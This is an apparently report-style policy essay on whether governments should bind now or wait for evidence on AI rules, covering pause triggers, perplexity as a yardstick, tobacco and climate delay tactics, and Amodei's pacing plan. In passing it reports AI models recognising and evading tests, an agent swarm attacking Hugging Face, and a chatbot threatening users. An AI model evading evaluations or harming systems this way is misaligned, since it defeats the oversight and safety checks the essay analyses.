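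Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a conditional agreement between the two rivals. Wagman, who formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, thinks Washington and Beijing could agree on which catastrophes to avoid even if they agree on little else. They would watch for shared warning signs and slow or pause specified work before a model became dangerous. The signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and unusual growth in computing power.

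Wagman's proposal would trigger a pause before the danger arrives, unlike many proposals for waiting. It also avoids negotiating a permanent speed limit. But the pause would begin when abilities were advancing faster than safeguards could keep up, and two governments could easily disagree about whether that had happened. Each sign used to trigger the pause needs a numerical threshold, an agreed way to measure it and someone to announce the result.

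Some signs are also easier for a rival to check than others. A rival could detect a large increase in computing power from power meters and chip registers, but only someone inside a company could tell how much of its research AI was doing. A government might therefore accept a compute trigger years before it could rely on the others.

Combining signs can make a trigger more accurate. Suppose each of three signs detects a real danger 70 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, independently. If any one sign can start a pause, 97 percent of dangers are detected, but there are false alarms 27 percent of the time. If two signs are required, 78 percent of dangers are detected, with false alarms about 3 percent of the time. These figures are too optimistic if a model that recognises tests can evade all three signs at once.

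### Perplexity as a yardstick

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports the newest proposal for a trigger, which Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time.

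They suggest *perplexity* as the measure, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean, so probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity has advantages as a signpost. It usually falls smoothly as developers use more compute and data, so it should give more warning than a test that models suddenly pass. Measuring it also takes little compute, and every company's model can be tested on the same text.

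Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

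These objections are strong if perplexity alone sets the limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company trying to stay within the limit would also want its model to look worse at prediction, which is easy to achieve. Comparing models with people is awkward too, because Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predicted the next token less well than even a small version of GPT-3, a model far less capable than people at most work.

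Perplexity could still be useful alongside other signposts. Measuring it at an agreed point early in training, before reinforcement learning, could give inspectors warning that a much stronger model was on the way. They would then need direct tests of dangerous abilities to decide what the finished model should be allowed to do.

### Thresholds that change when someone reaches them

A trigger can also fail because someone disputes the test result. A developer may argue that the test was unrealistic, or a government may accuse a rival of choosing tests that favour the rival's companies. If nothing happens until the dispute ends, every party that wants to continue has an incentive to dispute the result. The treaty can remove much of that incentive by starting the pause when the agreed laboratory reports its result and giving a panel 30 days to overturn the result.

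Another danger, as the companies' own policies show, is that whoever wrote a threshold may rewrite it. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025, the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. It acted before it had proof, as a good trigger requires. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard that was about to apply, which no longer required protection against some insiders who might steal the model's weights.

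In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense to stop while competitors carried on. OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Some revisions have made the policies stricter. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Companies also need to correct thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing. But when a company changes a threshold just before it applies, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is correcting the threshold or weakening it.

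Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their competitors' behaviour as a reason for flexibility, and a treaty is meant to solve that problem. A treaty would make it harder for one company or country to rewrite a trigger alone, but all the parties might still want to loosen it together once it threatened to stop profitable work. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting stricter triggers take effect at once and looser ones only after the full lead time. In the hacking example, the parties could raise the trigger from 11 hours to 23, but the 11-hour trigger would still apply for another 12 months.

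## Test calls to wait for better evidence

Many people who ask for more evidence about AI don't commit to anything as definite as a trigger. Some of them would support a rule if the evidence pointed that way. Others oppose any rule and ask for research because it sounds better than refusing. Both groups may use the same words, but in some older disputes, leaked papers and court cases later revealed what the people asking for evidence already knew.

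### Tobacco companies

On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote an internal memo about a forthcoming government report on smoking. He accepted that nicotine is addictive. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that senior executives knew of the dangers by the early 1960s. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) found that employees of the company and its parent, British American Tobacco, studied nicotine from 1962 to 1984.

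SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes a 1969 proposal in which someone at Brown & Williamson suggested using cigarette advertisements to answer the industry's critics. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, calling it the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In a memo dated 1 May 1972, Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, told the group's president that the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. As SourceWatch quotes the memo, the strategy included creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it" and promoting research as the only way to settle the question.

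In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, a civil case brought by the US government, Judge Kessler (2006) found that tobacco companies had falsely denied and minimised the harm of smoking for decades, although they recognised it in their own documents.

This is strong evidence of intent because the papers record both what the companies knew and what they planned to do about it. The famous line about doubt is weaker evidence on its own, since its author also wrote of putting across "the real facts" and may have believed the industry's version of them. Kessler also found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, so an independent doctor who asked for more research in 1955 could have been sincere.

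The industry kept using delay long after that. According to Landman and Glantz (2009), a Philip Morris strategy known as "sand in the gears" held up a government assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases from 1989 until it disbanded in 2002. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, who worked for Mobil, drafted a guide to climate science for the group. According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions was "well established and cannot be denied". He also explained why the theories of well-known sceptics were unconvincing. Coalition members removed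 both passages before publishing the guide.

Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry* reports that in the same month, the coalition's bulletin cited some of those sceptics and asserted that there was "no credible scientific evidence" that human activity had changed the climate. Bernstein was writing about the potential effect of emissions and the bulletin was about changes that had already happened, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. The deletions are better evidence of intent, because the coalition went on promoting sceptics whom its own adviser had rebutted.

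The draft doesn't show what each member company believed, so evidence about particular companies comes from other papers. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's communications, quoted an Exxon plan from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. He also quoted a 1998 memo, whose planners included Exxon and Chevron, that defined victory as getting the public and media to recognise uncertainties.

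### Ten years of acid rain research

Acid rain is a harder case to judge because the US government ran the research and much of it was good. By the late 1970s, scientists had linked sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants to acid lakes in the north-eastern United States and Canada. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year study, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP).

In *Acid Deposition*, Riordan, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official who managed part of the research, reports that opponents of new controls estimated they would cost up to $4 billion a year for as long as 20 years. The opponents first wanted to see what a recent 27 percent fall in emissions had achieved. President Ronald Reagan and his allies chose research instead of new controls, based on three assumptions: that the gaps in knowledge mattered to policy, that ten years of work could close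 many of them, and that widespread damage was unlikely in the next five to ten years. This was a proper option-value argument because it considered both the chance of learning and the harm that might occur in the meantime.

People who wanted controls agreed to accept research instead only on three conditions. Opponents had to show why each gap in the evidence was critical to the decision, the research plans had to offer a reasonable prospect of narrowing that gap within five to ten years, and the government had to pay for the research. The yearly research budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987.

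The results then became political. In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, the Canadian ecologist Schindler (1992) objects that the programme's 1987 summary counted a lake as damaged only if its pH was below 5, although studies had already found harm below pH 6, which is ten times less acidic than pH 5. By the programme's standard, a lake could lose about a third of its species and still count as undamaged. Schindler accuses officials of using the slogan "not enough is known" to put off controls.

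Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 without waiting for the final assessment. The amendments required power companies to cut their yearly sulphur dioxide emissions to 8.5 million tons below the 1980 level by 2010, according to the EPA (1999). The programme had released a final draft report in 1990 after spending $537 million, according to the Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*. Its integrated assessment, which compared the costs and benefits of controls, came out only after the law had passed. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, a 1991 article, describes the assessment as recently issued.

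Russell, in *NAPAP*, judges that the programme had "virtually nil" influence on the law, partly because it communicated its results too late. But the EPA credits it with giving the law a scientific basis. The early findings about where the acid came from may well have helped, even though the final assessment came too late for the decision.

The record doesn't prove that anyone designed the programme to cause delay. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the first assessment was late because managers had underestimated the time and staff needed to review it. J. Laurence Kulp, the director who resigned after the disputed summary, was still arguing against hurried controls in 1990 (Kulp, in *Acid Rain*), which suggests that he believed what he said. Even sincere research can help an industry that wants delay. The National Coal Association responded to the final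 draft by urging Congress to ease the planned controls, saying "there is time" to find cheaper ones.

The controls later beat their targets at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. This makes the ten years of waiting look hard to justify. However, part of the saving came from letting power companies trade emission allowances, and some of the bills Congress rejected in the 1980s would have made the largest plants install costly scrubbers instead.

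### When caution about early rules was right

Waiting did correct one fear about acid rain. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported that the programme found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops. A rule written in 1980 to save harvests would therefore have targeted the wrong problem.

Caution about binding rules succeeded more clearly in genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded. The next year, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the work, and many scientists lobbied against them. Tests indicated that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily colonise the human gut. Congress passed none of the bills, the institutes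 began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and the feared epidemics did not occur.

The biologists had a stake in the outcome too, but they stopped the riskiest experiments first, accepted interim rules and published what they found. Their success supports postponing a law while researchers work under temporary limits. It gives less support to postponing the temporary limits as well. The biologists also had some luck, because the guidelines did not bind private companies that did the same experiments with their own money.

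### Why delay is easy to win

A company often profits from every year without a rule, while each person at risk has little to gain from fighting for one. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year. A $50 million campaign pays for itself if it has more than a 5 percent chance of delaying the rule by one year. The industry only has to persuade people that the safety of its product is still an open question, without convincing them that the product is safe.

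People who call for waiting can also demand proof that can't arrive in time. If a technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that no disaster will happen in the next five years. Someone who insists on seeing a disaster first will therefore usually find no reason to act in that time, even though the danger was real throughout. The choice of measure can have the same effect, as the acid rain programme's pH threshold did.

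The regulated company may also hold the best evidence. In the bind-or-wait example, waiting was the better choice when decisive evidence had a 50 percent chance of arriving. If companies withhold what they know and that chance falls to 20 percent, binding becomes the better choice, because it loses 18.6 while waiting loses 19.4.

### What silence should imply

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The developer may have run a test that reveals whether it is. The developer can't fake the result but can hide it, and publishes it only if it shows that the system is safe.

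If the system is dangerous, the developer always says nothing. If the system is safe, the developer says nothing only when it hasn't run the test. Let *t* be the chance that it has. When the developer is silent, the chance of danger is

0.2 / [0.2 + 0.8(1 − t)].

| Chance that the developer has tested | Chance of danger, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

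Silence should therefore worry a government most when the developer almost certainly has results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers who reason this way can force a company to disclose everything, even when results come in many grades. If buyers assume that a silent company has average results, every company with above-average results will publish them. The average among the silent companies then falls, so the best of those publish too, and this continues until only the company with the worst results has nothing to gain by publishing.

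A company can have other reasons to withhold results, such as to protect trade secrets or to avoid publishing instructions for an attack. Those reasons are much weaker when a government testing institute offers to receive the results in confidence.

Selective publication also makes favorable results less informative. Suppose a safe system always passes a test and a dangerous one passes 30 percent of the time. One pass should lower the government's estimate of danger from 20 percent to 7 percent. But if the developer ran five independent tests and published only one that passed, the estimate should fall only to 17 percent, because a dangerous system would pass at least one of the five 83 percent of the time. Medical regulators address this problem by requiring companies to register clinical trials before the results are known. AI developers could register their safety tests in the same way.

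A duty to publish results is not enough if a company can avoid producing any. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes standard legal advice against writing down dangers in a company's products, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. In the example, a developer that stays ignorant lowers *t* and makes its silence look more innocent. Governments therefore have to require the tests as well as the reports.

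### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies against it. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, used similar language that September when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm.

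Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard favours dangers that are easy to measure and have happened before. They point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. They also argue that companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

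Critics compare some recent arguments against AI rules with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The wording is strikingly similar, which should make a reader suspicious, but it doesn't establish a motive, because an honest sceptic would use the same words. The critics also make a more specific complaint, that the 2024 article didn't disclose ties between five of its 17 authors and AI or technology companies.

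Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what a developer may do, and *process* rules, which govern how it works, for example by making it register models or report accidents. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States one.

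The two sides are closer than they sound. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 others, who this time listed company ties, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, protect outside researchers and require companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They accepted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty. They also recommended if-then commitments for governments, so that people who disagree about the danger can still plan a response together.

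There is still no agreement on how much evidence should justify a real limit. Process rules can't fully settle the question, because for some dangers the decisive evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Casper and colleagues understate the downside of model registration when they call it practically negligible. That is fair for a few rich companies filing a form, but an international register could expose commercial and military secrets.

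### Lobbying over American state laws

Much of the argument in the United States is about whether states may act while Congress waits. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That August, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single national policy over separate state laws. Its backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

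Newer proposals to override state AI laws would add federal rules in exchange. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

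These proposals all restrict the states, but they would have very different effects on what governments learn. The 2025 ban would have stopped states for ten years from demanding evidence, without putting any federal duty in its place. The June draft has an end date and would produce some evidence in the meantime. The lobbying shows that investors expect to gain from lighter or more uniform rules, but not that they are hiding a danger. No public record from an AI company yet matches the tobacco papers.

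### The case for delay

Someone who favors delay can accept that AI may be dangerous and still doubt that anyone knows which rule would help. In 2023, the compute used in training looked like a reasonable measure of danger. Within two years, companies were getting large improvements by letting models work on each problem for longer, which a limit on training alone would miss. A treaty based on training compute could have locked countries into that measure.

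Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton add that there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so such a number is a weak basis for policy. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before lawmakers write new rules. His firm would benefit from delay, but the question is a good one, because restricting an AI model achieves little if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine.

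Defenders can also point out that 50 sets of state rules would burden small companies more than large ones. They can add, as Rinehart does, that existing law already covers some of the harms. All this is a strong argument against detailed rules that are hard to change, but a poor one against mandatory tests or accident reports, which would help answer the questions that Casado, Narayanan and Kapoor raise.

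### Alarm as a tactic

Appeals to fear can serve private interests, just as appeals to doubt can. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition. An AI company that can afford a large compliance department might likewise welcome a licence that its smaller rivals can't afford. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, critics suspected this motive, and they suspected it again with *Pacing the Frontier*.

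The disclosure model also applies in this direction. A company that wants strict rules could publish its most frightening test results and withhold the reassuring ones, in which case a government should discount its warnings. The government should be just as skeptical if the company keeps the frightening results secret and asks people to trust its warning.

A self-interested warning can still be correct. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, backed international limits on them in 1986 while developing substitutes it could expect to sell. The limits were justified anyway. A government should therefore use a speaker's motive to decide what to check, not to dismiss the argument.

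### Five questions

The conditions that supporters of acid rain controls set in the 1980s can be extended into a test for anyone who wants governments to wait. With small changes, the test also applies to anyone who wants them to hurry.

| Question | For a call to wait | For a call to act now |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker name the evidence? | What would lead them to accept a rule? | What would lead them to drop or loosen it? |
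| Do they set a date? | When will governments decide, even if the evidence is incomplete? | When will the rule end or come up for review? |
| Do they support producing the evidence? | Will they accept mandatory tests and help pay for them? | Will they support research that might prove the rule needless? |
| Do they share what they hold? | Have they disclosed bad results? | Have they disclosed reassuring results and their own interests? |
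| Do they keep the other choice open? | Do they accept preparations for a later rule? | Do they accept ways to correct or withdraw it? |

The date has to fall before foreclosure, or a speaker could pass the test by promising to decide after the decision no longer matters. The question about sharing applies mainly to companies and governments, since most academics and campaigners have no secret results. Someone who fails the test may still be right about the policy, but a government shouldn't rely on their assurance that more evidence will settle the matter.

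Newsom's 2024 veto is a call for delay that did fairly well. His request for an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing was vague, and he set no firm deadline for a new law. But he asked a group of experts to propose safeguards and agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill and co-founded an AI company, so the group's independence was open to question. The group reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. On the day of the veto, an observer could have credited him only with supporting research. His later actions answered the questions about timing and about keeping a rule possible. The companies that had lobbied against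 the first bill would have to answer the question about sharing.

The open letter of March 2023 is a call for haste with a more mixed result. Its signatories asked AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, which would have produced useful knowledge, and they left most AI research alone. But they set no latest end date. They said that powerful systems should go ahead only once people were confident that the risks were manageable, without naming a test result that would justify such confidence. One prominent signatory, Elon Musk, had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month, and the letter listed only his other companies. A government that liked the idea could have fixed most of these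 faults by adding an end date, a list of tests and a requirement that signatories declare their interests.

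## Apply the steps to four proposed agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described four levels of international agreement on AI: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and full pacing or a pause. These differ in what countries would have to give up, how easy they would be to verify and who might sign, so the best time to make each one binding may also differ.

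### Amodei's plan

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The second is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no worse could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

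The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators. With their governments' help, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. They would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

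The four levels of agreement belong to the global step. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Amodei ranked them from most to least feasible: a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, or letting users make them; testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body; a speed limit; and full pacing or a pause.

The plan departs from Amodei's view in January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he thought some slowing was necessary, but he still rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined an American law that would include a speed limit.

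### How companies, critics and the White House responded

Sam Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He also said companies didn't need to wait for legislation to act on safety. He accepted that monitoring and other precautions would slow development, but said pacing did not mean stopping.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. He particularly disliked Amodei's idea of exempting those companies from parts of American competition law so they could coordinate. Cohere competes with these companies, but the objection is sound, because firms that agree to slow down could also agree to keep others out.

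Others doubted that the plan would work. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Wachter suggested making companies liable for the risks they create and limiting the electricity and water available to data centres. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that outside auditing remains voluntary and under companies' control until they settle and publish the terms. Tabassi also wants more work on scientifically valid tests, because regulation would carry less weight without them.

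The comparison with banks is incomplete. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator with a badge but no such backing can report a broken promise and must then rely on embarrassment.

The Trump administration adopted some of the plan's oversight mechanisms without the slowdown. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which describes a pledge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House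 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### A ban on plainly dangerous uses

Much of this ban already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, to which the United States and China belong, forbids states to make biological weapons by any method. It also requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. A new agreement would mainly have to specify what AI developers must do, such as building models that don't help users make these weapons and testing whether the safeguards work.

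A mistaken version would do little harm unless models also refused to help with vaccines or ordinary laboratory work, and few governments would want to withdraw a ban on helping people make plagues. Suppose a needless ban did a twentieth of the harm assumed in the bind-or-wait example, or 0.2 at first and 1 later. With the other numbers unchanged, binding would be better than waiting whenever the chance of danger was above about 1.3 percent.

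Delay matters most for open weights, because no later agreement can recall a published model that can guide someone through making a pathogen. The drafters would have to decide whether publishing such a model counts as letting users make weapons. Counting it would make the ban more burdensome and give China, whose companies make the best open models, more reason to refuse. But if the ban doesn't cover publication, it omits the route that is most dangerous to leave open. One compromise would require developers to test models for this ability before publishing the weights.

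Researchers can measure within months how much a model helps a novice build a biological weapon. Their findings would improve the safeguards, but it is hard to imagine a result that would make governments want to permit AI-assisted biological weapons, so waiting for more evidence has no option value.

Compliance with this ban is easier to check than compliance with most arms control agreements. A government can buy access to a foreign company's public model, or download an open one, and test whether it will help make a biological weapon. No country has to admit inspectors. Secret state programmes are harder to check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous hidden weapons programme, and the convention still has no inspection system. But even if a government cheated, the ban would be worth having if it stopped criminals and terrorists from using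 public models this way.

Both countries would probably sign, because neither gains when a terrorist starts an epidemic. A few days before the two presidents met in Washington, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement was unlikely but that there was an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

The analysis therefore favours binding now. That would change if safeguards strong enough to satisfy the ban were found to block a large share of legitimate medical research. In that case, governments should wait for better safeguards before fixing a standard in a treaty.

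### Testing before release

A testing rule delays products, but the delays don't have to add up. If each test takes a month and companies keep developing in the meantime, the tenth model is released about a month late, like the first. Writing a poor test into the treaty would be a worse mistake. Models would soon outgrow the test, as they outgrew the British cyber ranges, and companies would train their models to pass it even though it no longer measured danger. The parties could reverse most of that mistake if the tests were in an annex that they could easily update.

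Without testing, governments may learn what a model can do only after its weights are public, and they also lose information they need for other decisions. A testing agreement is unusual because it produces some of the evidence that people want to wait for. In the earlier example, a programme that raised the chance of decisive evidence from 50 to 80 percent was worth 2.4 to governments that had not yet accepted a limit.

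Such evidence can arrive within months for hacking and biology, but may never arrive for a model's tendency to misbehave, because models can recognise tests.

Other countries can partly check compliance today because releases are public. Their testers can rerun a published test on an open model and compare the result with the one its developer reported. They would usually have to test a closed model with its safeguards on, so the comparison would be less exact. They would learn nothing about models that companies use internally and never release. Amodei's evaluators could check those models in their own country, but neither Chinese nor American companies are likely to give laptops and badges to evaluators from the other country.

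A single global testing laboratory would raise the same fears about secrets, so the rival governments are more likely to accept shared methods that each applies to its own companies. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a step toward this. The reruns matter because each government would have a motive to go easy on its own companies.

Governments should bind themselves now to a short agreement to test the most capable models for a few named dangers before release, use common methods, and tell the other parties about any failure. The standards body can come later, once testers know which methods work. This advice would change if too many dangerous models passed the tests. In the earlier example, a testing programme became worthless once three-eighths of the dangerous systems with conclusive results wrongly passed. If careful trials with deliberately sabotaged models showed a similar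 rate, an international certificate would be worse than none.

### A speed limit on AI that improves itself

Huamani and Chan quote Amodei's argument for this limit. He says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

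Suppose automated research lets both countries advance at four times the old pace, and the leader is three months ahead. Its lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. If both slow to twice the old pace on the same day, the lead stays the same size, but the follower now needs six months to cover that distance instead of three. The leader gives up only the chance to pull further ahead. If the leader alone slows to twice the old pace, the follower gains two years of old-pace progress on it every year and catches up in six months.

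So Amodei is right that the leader gives up little by accepting a mutual limit, unless it had expected automated research to make its advantage decisive. But by the same calculation, China might refuse, since the limit would keep it behind for longer. China would need something in return, such as access to chips or medical advances. Amodei's plan makes such a trade harder, because he wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating.

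A needless speed limit would delay any benefits of faster research. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and people would die in each month of unnecessary delay. The rule itself is fairly easy to undo if the limit is set in an annex. A higher limit would take effect at once, whereas nobody can take back progress already made. However, a country that liked the old limit could block the increase.

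Delay would do serious harm here because faster AI research leaves less time for every other decision. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months ends between March and September 2027. Judging by the Council of Europe's convention, a treaty among many states would probably come too late even if his estimate is too short by half. The United States and China could act faster by themselves, and an American president can conclude some agreements without the Senate.

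Companies already hold most of the relevant evidence, including how much of the research AI does, how long each generation of models takes to build, and whether that time is shrinking. In June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. That figure is a useful indicator but a poor measure of research speed, because writing code may not be what limits research. Embedded evaluators could collect better figures within months.

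Verification is the weakest point, and the comparison with missiles doesn't hold for it. The missile treaties of the 1970s limited launchers, which satellites could count, but inspectors can measure automated research only from inside a company. In the earlier example, where a later limit was almost impossible to impose, binding now was better only if the chance of cheating stayed below about 12 percent. If a later limit were completely impossible, that threshold would rise only to about 16 percent. Nobody can promise such a low chance of undetected cheating with today's methods.

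That favours two timetables. The United States could limit its own companies now, for a fixed number of months, while it works on checks that China would accept. The example suggests that a short domestic limit would give up some of the US lead, but not necessarily all of it. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing today with almost no further preparation. Congress may also become more willing to require it. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses from January. Parekh also notes that Anthropic already operates a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit internally.

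A binding international limit should wait until there is a tested way to measure how quickly AI is improving AI inside another country's laboratories. If both sides accepted such a method, they should adopt the limit immediately.

### The case for prohibiting superintelligence now

At Amodei's hardest level, governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a proposal that goes further. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it.

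Supporters of a ban argue that governments could lift it if it proved mistaken, but that people who permanently lost control of a superintelligent system couldn't use what they had learned, however clear the evidence had become. The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies these dangers, turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep the useful AI they already have.

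Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States needs an agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

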